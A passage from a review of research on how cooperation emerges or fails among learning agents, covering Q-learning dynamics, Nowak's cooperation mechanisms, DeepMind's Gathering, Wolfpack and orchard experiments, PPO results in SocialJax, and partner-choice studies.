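The first term is selection. It is the replicator equation again, with its speed set by α and τ. The second term is exploration, which pushes x towards one half. In the game above, the two terms balance at 23% cooperation when τ is 1, at 10% when τ is 0.5, and below 1% when τ is 0.2. The agents learn that defecting earns a higher reward, and they sometimes cooperate only because the softmax rule makes them try both actions.

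The equation dates from 2003, and Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, point to an unstated assumption in its derivation that the agent updates both estimates at every step. In ordinary Q-learning, the agent updates only the estimate for the action it took, so its estimate for an action it rarely takes can stay wrong for a long time. Suppose two agents that ignore future rewards value defecting at 1, then both happen to start cooperating and come to value cooperating at 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, a single defection against a cooperator raises the estimate for defecting only from 1 to 1.4. It takes seven such defections for an agent to value defecting more than cooperating, and the agents rarely defect in the meantime.

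Goll and colleagues studied the same four payoffs and found settings in which Q-learners appeared to settle on cooperation. Their improved model shows that this cooperation was long-lasting but temporary. They also found that a higher discount factor could make the agents' policies oscillate without settling. The simpler equation describes learners that average over a large batch of interactions before each update, but Goll and colleagues report good agreement only for batches of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 interactions.

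Learners that usually take the action that looks best, but occasionally take a random one, can give a similar false impression. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a one-shot game in which a cooperator loses c and its partner gains b. Although defecting is always better, agents can end up cooperating most of the time if they start out optimistic and choose at random with a probability below 1 − √(c/b), which is about 29% for b = 2 and c = 1. Above that rate, they try defection often enough to value it correctly, and cooperation disappears. A researcher who sees independent learners cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma should therefore first run them for longer and with more random choices.

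### Five routes by which cooperation can persist

Nowak lists five mechanisms by which cooperation can evolve despite the replicator equation's prediction that defectors take over, and derives a condition for each. He uses the same game of costs and benefits. With benefit b = 5 and cost c = 2, it has the familiar payoffs T = 5 and R = 3, but P = 0 and S = −2.

| Route | Why cooperators can do well | Condition | With b = 5 and c = 2 |
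|---|---|---|---|
| Relatedness | They help agents that probably carry the same inherited policy | Relatedness r > c/b | Siblings (r = 0.5) but not cousins (r = 0.125) |
| Repeated meetings | A partner can return help or withhold it later | Probability w of another meeting > c/b | w above 0.4 |
| Reputation | Strangers can refuse to help a known defector | Probability of knowing a stranger's reputation > c/b | Above 0.4 |
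| Local interaction | Cooperators form clusters and help one another | b/c > average number of neighbours | A ring (2 neighbours) but not a square grid (4) |
| Group selection | Groups of cooperators grow and split faster | b/c > 1 + largest group size ÷ number of groups | Groups of up to 10 need at least 7 groups |

The condition for repeated meetings comes from comparing tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, with a strategy that always defects. If each meeting leads to another with probability w, two agents meet 1/(1 − w) times on average, so two tit-for-tat players each earn (b − c)/(1 − w). A defector facing tit-for-tat earns b once and nothing afterwards. Tit-for-tat therefore resists defectors if (b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to w > c/b. In the original game, with P = 1 and S = 0, the same comparison gives w > (T − R)/(T − P) = 0.5.

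The same reasoning gives the reputation rule. Among cooperators who refuse to help anyone they know to be a defector, a cooperator earns b − c per encounter, while a defector earns b only from those who don't know its reputation.

These two routes can protect cooperation but not start it. With w = 0.8, for example, two tit-for-tat players earn 15 each and two defectors earn nothing. When the two types meet, the tit-for-tat player loses 2 and the defector earns 5. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat earns more than defection only if it already makes up more than a sixth of the population. When the condition for relatedness, local interaction or group selection holds, cooperators do better than defectors whatever their share of the population, so even a few can spread. The group selection condition, however, assumes weak selection and groups that rarely split.

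When two players use tit-for-tat, one accidental defection sets off a long run of retaliation. Nowak describes two strategies that handle such mistakes better. Generous tit-for-tat forgives a defection with probability 1 − c/b, where c is the cost of cooperating and b is the benefit to the other player. This probability is 0.6 when c/b is 0.4. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. He considers tit-for-tat better at starting cooperation among defectors and win-stay, lose-shift better at maintaining it.

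### Whether reward learners can use the same routes

Nowak's conditions apply to strategies that spread through reproduction or imitation. An agent that learns only from its own rewards doesn't copy others, so the conditions don't automatically apply to it. Geng and colleagues worked out when a cooperative policy is stable for Q-learners, meaning that no agent can raise its discounted return by changing its action in any situation it can recognise.

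For two agents that remember only the last round, tit-for-tat fails this test. Against a tit-for-tat partner, a patient learner does best by always cooperating and an impatient one by always defecting, so neither has a reason to copy the partner's moves. Win-stay, lose-shift passes if the agents are patient enough. An agent that defects once against it earns b, then both agents defect and earn nothing in the next round before returning to cooperation. Over those two rounds the agent gets b instead of (b − c) + γ(b − c), so cooperating is better if γ > c/(b − c). With b = 5 and c = 2, the discount factor γ must exceed 0.67, while Nowak's rule requires w to exceed only 0.4. Zheng and colleagues describe earlier work that also found Q-learners using win-stay, lose-shift when they cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

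Tit-for-tat reappears if agents learn which strategy to use, instead of learning each move separately. In Geng and colleagues' simulation of such agents, they first favoured constant defection, then tit-for-tat, then its generous version. They kept switching between strategies after that, but nearly always cooperated. This fits Nowak's view that tit-for-tat helps cooperation get started.

Reputation sustains cooperation among reward learners too, but they also have to be patient. Under a simple rule that labels an agent good when it helps and bad when it doesn't, γ times the probability of knowing a stranger's reputation must exceed c/b. Geng and colleagues derived this condition for agents that already refuse to help those with a bad label, so the agents only had to learn to help those with a good one.

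In most of the simulations, agents began as defectors and still reached cooperation, although mutual defection was also stable. Chance made this possible, because an agent that learns from a small batch of interactions sometimes sees an unrepresentative sample, and the error can shift its estimates enough for it to begin cooperating. These fluctuations shrink with the square root of the batch size, and the rate of switching falls exponentially as batches grow. In a Stag Hunt, agents with small batches soon moved from defection to cooperation, while those with large batches kept defecting. A model that assumes infinitely large batches will therefore not show these switches. The simulations used a discount factor of 0.999, so they are evidence about extremely patient agents.

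### When defection ruins the environment

None of the five routes needs a food supply. In the worlds with apples or prey, a greedy agent also leaves less to eat later. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a minimal version of this with two agents and two states. In the rich state, the agents play the game of costs and benefits. If both cooperate, they stay there. If either defects, they move to a barren state, where both earn nothing. At each step in the barren state, they return to the rich one with probability q, whatever they do.

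Take b = 5 and c = 2 again, so that R = 3 and T = 5, with γ = 0.5 and q = 0.5. If both agents always cooperate in the rich state, being there is worth 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + …, or 3/(1 − 0.5) = 6, to each of them. The barren state pays nothing now and has an even chance of recovering by the next step, so its value V satisfies

V = 0.5 × (0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × V)

which gives V = 2. An agent that defects once and then goes back to cooperating gets 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. Cooperating and defecting once are therefore worth exactly the same.

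For other values, cooperating is better if

γ > c/(b − qc)

More patient agents have more reason to cooperate. At γ = 0.6, cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting once about 6.9. A larger temptation favours defection, and so does faster recovery, because an agent has less reason to protect a resource that recovers quickly. If the barren state always recovers after one step, defecting once is worth 6.5 at γ = 0.5, compared with 6 for cooperating.

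The barren state here deters defection, as retaliation does between agents that remember each other, but these agents need no such memory because the state of the land itself reduces a defector's later rewards. If the barren state lasts for one step, the threshold for γ is c/(b − c), the same as for win-stay, lose-shift. If it never ends, the threshold is c/b, the same as for a partner that responds to one defection by defecting forever.

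Cooperation also depends on a reliable partner. Cooperating always lowers an agent's immediate payoff by 2, and it keeps the land rich only if the partner cooperates too. Keeping the land rich is worth 0.5 × (6 − 2) = 2 at γ = 0.5, so at this balance point any doubt about the partner makes defection better. If the partner is certain to defect, the land will turn barren anyway and cooperating only lowers the agent's payoff, so even very patient agents can get stuck in mutual defection.

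Whether cooperation is stable also depends on how the land recovers. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* models land that still yields some benefit in its poor state but recovers only if both agents cooperate. Unconditional cooperation is then stable if γ exceeds the cost c divided by the difference between the benefits in the two states. With benefits of 5 and 2 and a cost of 1, this threshold is one third.

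### Why exploration can help a collapsed population recover

A trapped pair would need to try cooperating again, and exploration makes them do so. In Geng and colleagues' two-state game, an agent's preference for cooperating in the rich state, z = ln(x/(1 − x)), changes according to

dz/dt = (Q_C − Q_D) − ηz

The parameter η sets the strength of exploration and has the same effect as the softmax temperature. The term −ηz steadily weakens any preference, so an agent can keep a strong preference only if the action it favours remains worth much more. Without this term the agent never forgets, so its choices still reflect any advantage defection had long ago.

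The numbers below follow from the equation with the values in the study's main figure (b = 5, c = 1, q = 0.05 and γ = 0.9). With weak exploration (η = 0.5), two defectors settle at about 13% cooperation. At that level, cooperating lowers an agent's immediate payoff by 1 and raises its expected future payoff by only 0.06, because the partner rarely cooperates at the same time. Pairs that start below about 47% cooperation settle at the same level.

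With η = 1.5 the trap disappears. Even if cooperating brought no future gain, the cost of 1 would reduce cooperation only to 34%. At that rate, the rich state lasts often enough to make the future gain 0.44. This shrinks the advantage of defecting, so both agents cooperate more, which raises the gain again. Once cooperation passes about 48%, the gain exceeds the cost, and the pair reaches almost complete cooperation. Geng and colleagues found that every starting point they tried at this setting led to cooperation. But too much exploration prevents this. At η = 5.5 the agents choose almost at random and cooperate about 51% of the time.

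This result applies to two agents that estimate the value of their actions accurately before their policies change much. The study also simulated Matching Pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. The agents' learning rate for values was 100,000 times their learning rate for policies. Without exploration, patient agents' policies changed chaotically, and the simulations eventually diverged from the theory's predictions. A little exploration (η = 0.1) removed the chaos and let the agents settle on playing each side half the time.

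### A resource that responds too fast

With a thousand agents and one shared resource, the outcome can depend on how quickly the resource reacts. Wang, Hua and Liu (2026), in *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback*, let a stock n range from 0 (exhausted) to 1 (full). In their main setting, each round of learning changes the stock by

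(1/ε) × n(1 − n)(3x − 1)

where x is the average probability of cooperating and ε is the response time. The stock grows if x is above one third and shrinks if it is below. If a round's loss exceeds what is left, the stock becomes 0 and stays there.

Suppose the stock is half full and only 20% of agents cooperate (these starting values are invented). With a slow response, ε = 10, the stock falls from 0.5 to 0.49 in the first round. With a fast response, ε = 0.1, the formula gives a loss of 1.0, so the resource is gone before any agent can learn from the consequences.

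In one version of the model, an empty stock gives the Prisoner's Dilemma from the start of this section, and a full stock gives a game in which cooperating always has the higher payoff. In between, cooperators' payoff exceeds defectors' by (2n − 1)(1 + x), which is positive whenever the stock is more than half full. When the stock is about half full, the two actions have similar payoffs, so softmax learners drift towards choosing each half the time. The stock grows when more than a third of choices are cooperative, so it grows here, which makes cooperating more attractive. Starting from little cooperation, Wang and colleagues' population completed this rise in stock and cooperation when ε was 10. When ε was 0.1, 2 or 5, the stock ran out first and defection took over.

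They also reversed the payoffs, so that an exhausted resource favoured cooperation and a full one favoured defection. With ε = 0.1 the resource again vanished almost at once, and it stayed exhausted even though cooperation then rose.

The collapse is permanent because the resource in the model cannot regrow from zero. A bare patch in the 2017 orchard also stays bare for the rest of the episode, but barren land in the two-state game always recovers eventually. The warning about fast resources therefore applies most strongly to stocks that agents can wipe out completely.

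Wang and colleagues use equations that replace each agent's neighbours with the population average. They tested this approximation by simulating populations on four kinds of network. The typical error in the level of cooperation and in the stock was around 0.01, and it generally fell as they added agents or links. The equations were visibly less accurate on networks that link agents close together in space, where neighbours tend to resemble one another. Agents searching for food on a map interact in much the same way, so the approximation is least reliable for the simulated worlds most relevant to this report.

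### Learners on a network

*Emergent Fast-Slow Dynamics in Multi-Agent Q-Learning for Networked Stochastic Games* (Geng, Barfuss and Chen, 2026) keeps more of the local detail. Each agent plays a separate two-state game with each of its neighbours, so every link in the network has its own rich or poor state. An exact theory would need to follow all the agents at once, because an agent's rewards depend on its neighbours, theirs depend on their neighbours, and so on. Geng and colleagues avoid this by treating a neighbour's neighbours as statistically similar to an agent's direct neighbours.

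These models also rely on states changing much faster than policies. The speed of state changes doesn't depend on the learning rate α, while the average change in the estimates is proportional to α and the effect of random fluctuations is proportional to α². At α = 0.001, the states reach their long-run frequencies before the policies have noticeably changed, and the noise almost cancels out, so a deterministic equation can describe how the whole population learns.

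To check the theory, the authors simulated 100 agents on a lattice and averaged ten runs. Cooperating reduced an agent's payoff by 0.5 and raised its partner's by 5 in the rich state or 1.2 in the poor one. The next state was rich with probability 0.8 if both agents cooperated and 0.3 if either defected. The state frequencies matched the theory after a single step, and the agents' policies followed the predicted curves closely. Cooperation took over in both states, although each state alone was a Prisoner's Dilemma.

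Among cooperators, the rich state is worth 3.8 more than the poor one. Cooperating raises the chance of being in the rich state next by 0.5, so at a discount factor of 0.8 it brings a gain of 0.8 × 0.5 × 3.8 = 1.52, which is more than the 0.5 that a cooperator gives up. When both states had a benefit of 1.2, this gain vanished and cooperation didn't emerge.

The theory fitted well for learning rates below about 0.001. Applying it to faster learners would be risky because their policies can change while the states are still settling.

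Agents with more neighbours learned faster in these simulations because each update averaged over more games. But in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, agents reached cooperation sooner on sparser networks, probably because they started in a stable state of defection. More data helps a population that is already moving towards cooperation, while a population stuck in defection can escape only through the errors that come with less data.

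Larger groups failed in the orchard, but having many neighbours did not prevent cooperation in the lattice study's model. Each game there involves only two agents and a state that belongs to them alone, so adding neighbours does not dilute an agent's influence on any state. Group size did matter in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, where Geng and colleagues had each group share one state. A group's contributions were multiplied by 2.8 in the rich state and by 1.2 in the poor one, and the chance of degradation equalled the share of defectors. Full cooperation was stable only in groups smaller than 2.8 + γ(2.8 − 1.2), which means at most four agents even if they are very patient. In simulations of 105 agents, cooperation emerged in groups of three and became less common as groups grew.

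All of these models treat cooperation as a single action. Barfuss (2024), in *Supplementary Information for Collective Cooperative Intelligence*, contrasts this with cooperation that agents must learn from scratch. The difference matters most for the predictions about exploration. In the two-state game, an agent can try cooperation with one random choice. In the orchard, it has to leave a patch alone for many steps before it sees any benefit. If each step has a one-in-ten chance of being replaced by a random action, the agent has only about a 12% chance of waiting twenty steps without interruption. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that extra randomness in individual steps may disrupt cooperative behaviour instead of helping agents discover it.

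## Experiments with small groups competing for food

In 2017, two studies from the AI company DeepMind put agents in worlds where they had to learn both whether to fight or work together and how to do it. Leibo and colleagues built the two-agent games Gathering and Wolfpack, and Perolat and colleagues built a twelve-agent orchard. Both studies trained their agents with Q-learning, an algorithm that is now dated, but researchers still use versions of the games and still disagree about what happened in the orchard.

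### Gathering

In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth a reward of 1 each. An apple reappears a fixed number of steps after an agent picks it, regardless of how many other apples are nearby, so the agents can't destroy the food supply as they can in the orchard. Two hits from an agent's beam remove its rival from the game for a set time. As in the orchard, hitting a rival brings no reward in itself.

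Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to reappear and how long a hit agent stayed out of the game. After 40 million training steps (40,000 episodes), agents attacked more often when apples were scarcer or removals were longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When an attack rate changed later, it almost always rose.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why the supply of apples and the time a hit agent stays out both matter. Suppose two agents share 0.1 apples per step, so that each gets 0.05, and one stops eating for 10 steps to chase and hit the other. The attacker gives up 0.5 apples. If the rival then stays out for 25 steps, the attacker gains the rival's share of 1.25 apples. If the rival stays out for only 5 steps, the attacker gains 0.25 apples, less than it gave up. If apples are so plentiful that each agent already collects them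 as fast as it can move, the attacker gains nothing by removing its rival. Leibo and colleagues found that even patient agents didn't learn to attack in their most abundant worlds.

Most of the Gathering worlds that met the conditions for a social dilemma were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Greed motivates aggression because an aggressive agent has a chance to get all the apples. Fear motivates it because a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets time alone with the apples, while two aggressive agents each get some by taking turns removing each other.

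*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) still uses Gathering, but to test policies that language models write. Its map has about 120 places for apples and a respawn timer of 25 steps, so up to 4.8 apples can reappear per step. Four agents could not collect them that fast, so on a map like this the incentive to fight depends heavily on the number of agents.

### Wolfpack

In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal, and either can capture it by touching it. If the other wolf is within a set distance, called the capture radius, both receive a team reward. Otherwise, the wolf that made the capture receives a smaller reward. Leibo and colleagues explain the difference by supposing that two wolves could protect a carcass from scavengers better than one.

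The average number of wolves at each capture rose with the team bonus and with the capture radius. A larger bonus makes up for more time spent finding or waiting for a partner.

The effect of the radius is harder to interpret. The area around the prey is diamond-shaped, so it would cover 13 squares at radius 2 and 85 at radius 6. A partner that wandered at random would be in range over six times as often with the larger radius. The measure could therefore rise even if the wolves hadn't changed how they hunted. The distance between the wolves at each capture would be a better measure for comparing radii.

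Depending on the settings, the payoffs in Wolfpack matched the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or the Stag Hunt.

### Same dilemma, different skills

Gathering and Wolfpack can therefore both reduce to a Prisoner's Dilemma. A model that contained only the payoffs would treat them as the same game and predict the same behaviour in both. Leibo and colleagues tested this by changing the agents instead of the worlds:

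| Change to the agents | Attacks in Gathering | Hunting alone in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| More patience (a higher discount factor) | More | More |
| More stored experience | Fewer | Less |
| A larger neural network | More | Less |

Larger networks led to more defection in Gathering but less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues' explanation is that a larger network makes it easier to learn the harder skill in each game, which is fighting in Gathering and teamwork in Wolfpack. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival, but to attack it has to line up a beam with a moving target. In Wolfpack, a wolf can hunt alone while ignoring its partner, but to hunt as a team it has to adjust to its partner's position.

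This explanation fits the results, but the study didn't directly vary the difficulty of the skills. If the explanation is right, small networks should also attack more often with a wider beam, which needs less careful aim.

DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, a summary for general readers, reports that agents with larger networks attacked more at every level of scarcity. DeepMind also likens the trained agents to "homo economicus", the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. The effect of network size counts against that comparison, because a perfectly rational agent would already know how to aim. Leibo and colleagues more cautiously say that their model covers only cooperation that arises from habit, without conscious deliberation.

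In the mathematical models, patient agents had more reason to cooperate because defecting brought a reward now and a loss later, through retaliation or ruined land. Patience has the opposite effect in Gathering, where an attacker gives up apples now and collects more later, while its rival is away.

In the invented example, with a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that attacks gives up 0.48 apples in discounted value and gains 1.00. With a discount factor of 0.9, it loses 0.33 and gains only 0.16, so an impatient agent does better to keep eating. Leibo and colleagues suggest this kind of explanation for Gathering. They don't explain why patient wolves hunted alone more often, even though one might expect patience to help a wolf wait for its partner.

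Stored experience is the set of recent steps from which an agent learns. The default version held 100,000 steps, or 100 episodes, and the larger version held ten times as many. Leibo and colleagues think that in Gathering, the extra experience helped agents dodge the beam more than it helped them aim. In Wolfpack, it gave them more chances to learn to coordinate.

### Three phases in the orchard

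In the orchard, apples regrow more slowly when fewer are left nearby, and not at all once a patch is bare. Perolat and colleagues trained twelve agents there and saw three phases, which they call naivety, tragedy and maturity.

At first the agents moved at random and ate any apples they reached. They were too unskilled to deplete the orchard, and the total harvest was close to the highest it would ever be. The agents gradually learned to head for the densest patches. The beam was useless while food was plentiful, and they soon stopped firing it.

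From about episode 900, the agents harvested so fast that the apples had no time to regrow. At the worst point, the orchard was bare by about halfway through each episode. Every agent had become better at finding and reaching apples, but each collected less because the others had improved too.

The harvest began to recover at about episode 1,500. Agents had discovered that when very few apples were left, they could hit a rival and take an apple it would otherwise have eaten. They then learned to do the same when apples were less scarce. Hits became steadily more common, the apples began to last for the whole episode, and the total harvest rose slightly above its original level.

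The orchard recovered because agents don't eat while they are out of the game. Each hit removes an agent for 25 of the 1,000 steps, so keeping an average of four agents out takes 160 hits per episode, or about one every six steps.

When Perolat and colleagues trained agents without a beam, the agents often ate all the apples before the end of the episode, even late in training, so the beam was important to the recovery. But we can't tell from this comparison whether the beam helped only by removing agents or also by making them avoid patches where a rival might hit them.

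### Territory and inequality

Perolat and colleagues studied this second possibility by giving the beam to only one of the twelve agents. That agent learned to keep the others out of a small part of the map. It harvested this territory sustainably, while the other eleven usually exhausted the rest of the orchard. It also collected more apples than they did.

Inside its territory, the armed agent was in almost the same position as an agent alone in the orchard. Any apple it left would help more apples grow, and it would eat those itself. The unarmed agents could not count on this, because a rival could take whatever they left.

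The researchers then gave every agent a beam again and compared maps whose four regions had one entrance each, three entrances each, or no walls. Rewards were most unequal when each region had a single entrance, which made the region easiest to defend. The first agent to learn to keep others out could take most of the apples for a long time.

How long this advantage lasted depended on the map. When the four regions were equally productive, the other agents eventually caught up. On another map, the apples in one region were closer together and so regrew faster. On that map, the agent that was most successful early in training stayed ahead throughout. On the maps with several entrances or no walls, early success brought no lasting advantage.

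Perolat and colleagues point out that people have also divided shared resources into territories, both in fishing communities and while playing a similar game in a laboratory.

### Is exclusion cooperation?

The orchard lasts longer and the group eats more when agents remove one another. To see whether this also benefits each agent, Perolat and colleagues trained agents for 3,000 episodes, then drew a Schelling diagram comparing those that used the beam with those that didn't. Beam users earned more no matter how many others used the beam, so the equilibrium was for all twelve agents to use it. But the total harvest was highest when five agents used it.

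Using the beam therefore looks like defection, since each agent gains by using it but the group suffers when all of them do. Yet the group also did worse when no agents used it than when five did. The peaceful agents in this comparison had not learned to leave enough apples, so they needed beam users to reduce their numbers. Once more than five agents were peaceful, each additional peaceful agent raised the remaining beam users' harvest and lowered the other peaceful agents' harvest.

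Later papers give conflicting accounts of the recovery. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach and colleagues, 2026) describes agents in the last phase as harvesting more sustainably, balancing immediate reward against preserving the orchard. *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) attributes the recovery to agents excluding competitors, not to voluntary restraint. The run without the beam supports Wu and Silva's account, because agents that couldn't exclude one another didn't learn enough restraint to save the orchard.

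The recovery also doesn't fit Barfuss and colleagues' definition of cooperation, which requires agents to act together voluntarily even when they would gain more by being selfish. An agent benefits from firing the beam, and the agent it hits has no choice but to stop eating.

In the orchard, hits became more common as the harvest recovered, so the agents were excluding one another by force. Dividing up land can be a form of cooperation, as when neighbouring fishers agree to respect a boundary, but with an agreement like that the apples would have lasted with few hits. The agent with its own territory did show restraint, but only it benefited.

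To help settle the question, a researcher could take agents from the last phase, switch off their beams and prevent any further learning. If the orchard survived, the agents must have learned some restraint while the beam was protecting it. If it collapsed, any restraint they had learned wasn't enough on its own. Perolat and colleagues trained agents that never had a beam, so their result doesn't show whether some restraint developed alongside the fighting. On the evidence so far, the recovery is better described as sustainable exclusion than as cooperation.

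### Trade and tolerated theft

*Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Garbus and Pollack, 2023) describes a world in which agents had no beam or other way to attack. Four agents gathered fruit on one side of a map and greens on the other. An agent received a reward of 1 for each step on which it ate both foods, but only 0.1 if it ate one. At night, agents lost up to 10 points per step unless they stayed by a campfire in the middle. An agent had time to empty only one patch a day, so it usually reached the fire with one kind of food and had nothing to do until morning.

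Agents could pick up food and put down half a unit at a time. For about 55,000 rounds of training, they only ate what they had gathered, and then they began to trade. In four of the five runs, they formed two pairs. Each partner put down half a unit of food, then they swapped places and picked up what the other had left. A trade raised an agent's total reward by about 4.5, while giving away half a unit for nothing lowered it by about 0.5.

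The researchers took control of individual agents and tried to cheat their partners. They never succeeded, because standing a square apart gave the partners a chance to take their food back, and they always did so in time. Stealing from a trade between two other agents was easier, and the researchers managed it with seven of the eight pairs.

In the fifth run, one agent gathered both foods for itself, and the other three had to divide what remained. Before trading, one of these three put down some greens. A second went to collect them, which left the first free to trade with the third. When the researchers prevented the first agent from giving up these greens, the second got in the way of the trade. Garbus and Pollack compare this to tolerated theft, in which an animal gives up food because defending it would leave it worse off. Similar behaviour appeared in three of ten further runs, in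 which one food was more plentiful than the other.

Trading is a better example of cooperation than exclusion because both partners gain, even though each could try to take food without giving any. The same agents meet repeatedly, which is one of Nowak's conditions for cooperation to last. But agents often traded little or nothing with others when the researchers kept their usual partner away, which means many had learned to trade with a particular partner rather than with agents in general.

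Trading also depended on a heavy penalty for being out at night. When the maximum penalty was 3 instead of 10, agents stayed out after dark to gather both foods, traded less and earned less in total. With no penalty, some agents put down food they didn't need, but others rarely gave anything in return.

### What newer algorithms do

Many researchers now use proximal policy optimisation (PPO) instead of Q-learning for these games. In SocialJax, Guo and colleagues used PPO to train seven agents in three versions of the orchard. One was open, one had rooms with a single entrance, and one had rooms with two entrances, so defending a room took two agents. The table shows the average return for different levels of concern for others, measured by how much an agent valued another agent's apple compared with its own.

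| Value of another agent's apple | Open map | One entrance per room | Two entrances per room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (own reward only) | 67 | 71 | 69 |
| 0.25 | 70 | 191 | 136 |
| 0.5 | 283 | 311 | 292 |
| 0.75 | 393 | 323 | 328 |
| 1 (common reward) | 420 | 338 | 342 |

Agents that learned from their own reward alone exhausted all three orchards. Walls didn't help these agents, although the agents could have used a beam to defend the rooms. Walls did help agents with a little concern for others. When that concern was set to 0.25, the agents' return more than doubled in the map with single entrances but hardly changed in the open one.

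In the open orchard, most of the improvement came between 0.25 and 0.5. Willis and colleagues found a similarly sharp change in their seven-agent orchard, where the average total reward rose from 295 to 540 when agents valued another's apple at two fifths of their own instead of a third.

The SocialJax results don't show that PPO itself prevents a recovery like the one in 2017, because apples also regrew more slowly. A bare square with one apple nearby had a 0.1% chance of regrowing its apple on each step, compared with 1% in 2017, so it took an average of 1,000 steps to refill instead of 100. There might have been few apples left to protect by the time agents learned to remove their rivals.

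Caftory and colleagues provide better evidence that the algorithm matters. They reproduced the 2017 results with Q-learning, although the agents took a long time to reach stable behaviour. When they used PPO with the same reward for eating apples, the agents exhausted the orchard and never recovered, even with long training and different settings. PPO agents did learn to harvest sustainably when the researchers replaced this reward with one that a model had learned from the group's results over whole episodes.

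Caftory and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from stored experience. A Q-learning agent can keep learning from steps it took before the orchard collapsed, while standard PPO learns only from its latest behaviour. Once all the agents are greedy, PPO can learn only from the results of greedy behaviour. The researchers didn't test this explanation by adding stored experience to their PPO agents.

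Differences in exploration are another possible cause. In the 2017 study, the share of actions that agents took at random declined only to a tenth, so they never completely stopped trying the beam. A PPO agent, by contrast, can reduce the probability of an action almost to zero. If it stops firing while apples are plentiful, it may rarely find out that firing has become useful.

Neither the 2017 agents nor the PPO agents learned enough restraint from their own rewards to save the orchard. The 2017 recovery came from exclusion, and the PPO agents didn't learn to fight effectively enough to repeat it. Their failure therefore doesn't mean that newer agents are less cooperative.

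Other algorithms can fail in the same way. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) trained independent actor-critic agents, which learn a policy along with an estimate of how well it will do. Their harvest peaked early in training, but by the end they were leaving hardly any apples on the map. Their rewards were still very equal, so equality can mean that every agent helped deplete the apples. The 2017 agents, by contrast, became more unequal when territories were easy to defend.

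Restraint might still be stable if agents could reach it. In SocialJax, Guo and colleagues compared agents trained on a common reward with agents trained on their own rewards. In all three orchards, an agent got more reward by cooperating if all the others cooperated, so the main reason to defect was the risk that others would. This differs from the 2017 comparison, in which using the beam always brought more reward. But cooperation was fragile. In the open orchard, a single defector could greatly reduce everyone else's harvest by taking the last apple in a patch. In the map with single entrances, it took more than one defector to do as much damage, because a defector that had emptied one room still had to find its way into the other.

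PPO agents cooperate more readily when teamwork brings an immediate reward. In a mining game in SocialJax, an agent can dig iron alone for a reward of 1. If two to four agents mine the same gold within three steps, each receives 8. Agents trained on their own rewards earned 446 and mined more than half as much gold as agents trained on a common reward, which earned 726. In the river game, where cleaning brings no immediate reward, agents trained on their own rewards earned nothing.

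Language models can work out that they should leave apples to regrow, but they don't always keep doing it. In Guo and colleagues' OpenSocialJax experiments, teams of five copies of Claude Opus 5.5 kept their orchards alive much longer than teams of any other model. Their orchards lasted longest in the second of five trials. From the third trial on, almost all the agents wrote in their notes that saving apples had no benefit because the others would take them.

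## Experiments that add partner choice, reputation or social preferences

An agent in the orchard cannot control who eats the apples it leaves unless it can drive others away, and it gains nothing when others benefit from its restraint. Researchers have tested the effect of changing one of these conditions. Some give agents a choice of partners, information about how others have behaved, or more varied partners to train against. Others change the reward itself, so the designer builds in more of the cooperation. Many of these experiments again use the Prisoner's Dilemma.

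### Leaving a bad partner

Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Defection at First Sight*, studied 20 Q-learners that played the Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs for 20 rounds per episode, with payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. After each round, either agent could leave, and both then got new partners at random from the free agents. An agent knew nothing about a new partner, but from their second round together it could respond to that partner's last move. Each agent learned one policy for first meetings and another for all later rounds with the same partner.

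Agents matched at random quickly learned to defect. When agents could leave, about 75% of games ended in mutual cooperation after 5 million episodes.

Here too, agents learned to defect first, and within about 100 episodes they were defecting against strangers. An agent that left its partner would almost certainly meet defection from the next one, so most stayed after the first round. They then learned to leave partners that defected in later rounds and stay with those that cooperated, a rule called Out-for-Tat. Tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation replaced defection in the longer relationships only after this rule had spread. The initial defection works as a "hazing period" that agents must repeat with each new partner.

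Hazing alone isn't enough to deter cheating. Two agents that defect once and then cooperate earn 1 + 19 × 3 = 58 each in a 20-round episode. An agent that defects in the first round, exploits a cooperator in the second and then switches partners earns 1 + 5 every two rounds, or 60 in total. Cheating would earn slightly more if there were always a new cooperator to exploit. In the trained population, such cooperators were rarely available because they stayed together, so defectors mostly met one another and earned 1 per round.

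Two tit-for-tat players that defect when they meet would keep defecting against each other. To start cooperating, a pair needs one agent that cooperates regardless of what the other does, or a random cooperative move. The final population contained both tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators.

Russell and colleagues gave agents the option to leave, and the agents learned when to use it. The comparison with random matching doesn't isolate the effect of partner choice, because random matching also removes repeated meetings, which can sustain cooperation even when agents can't choose their partners. Giving agents more flexibility, through separate policies for the first, second and later rounds, didn't help. Most agents defected in the first two rounds, and mutual cooperation reached only about 60% after 10 million episodes.

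### Choosing whom to play

In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, by Leung, Turrini and colleagues, each of 30 agents chose a partner in every round, and the chosen agent couldn't refuse. When agents remembered only the last move each of the others had made against them, fewer than 20% of games ended in mutual cooperation. The share rose to just over 40% when the chosen agent also updated its estimate of how good a partner the chooser was.

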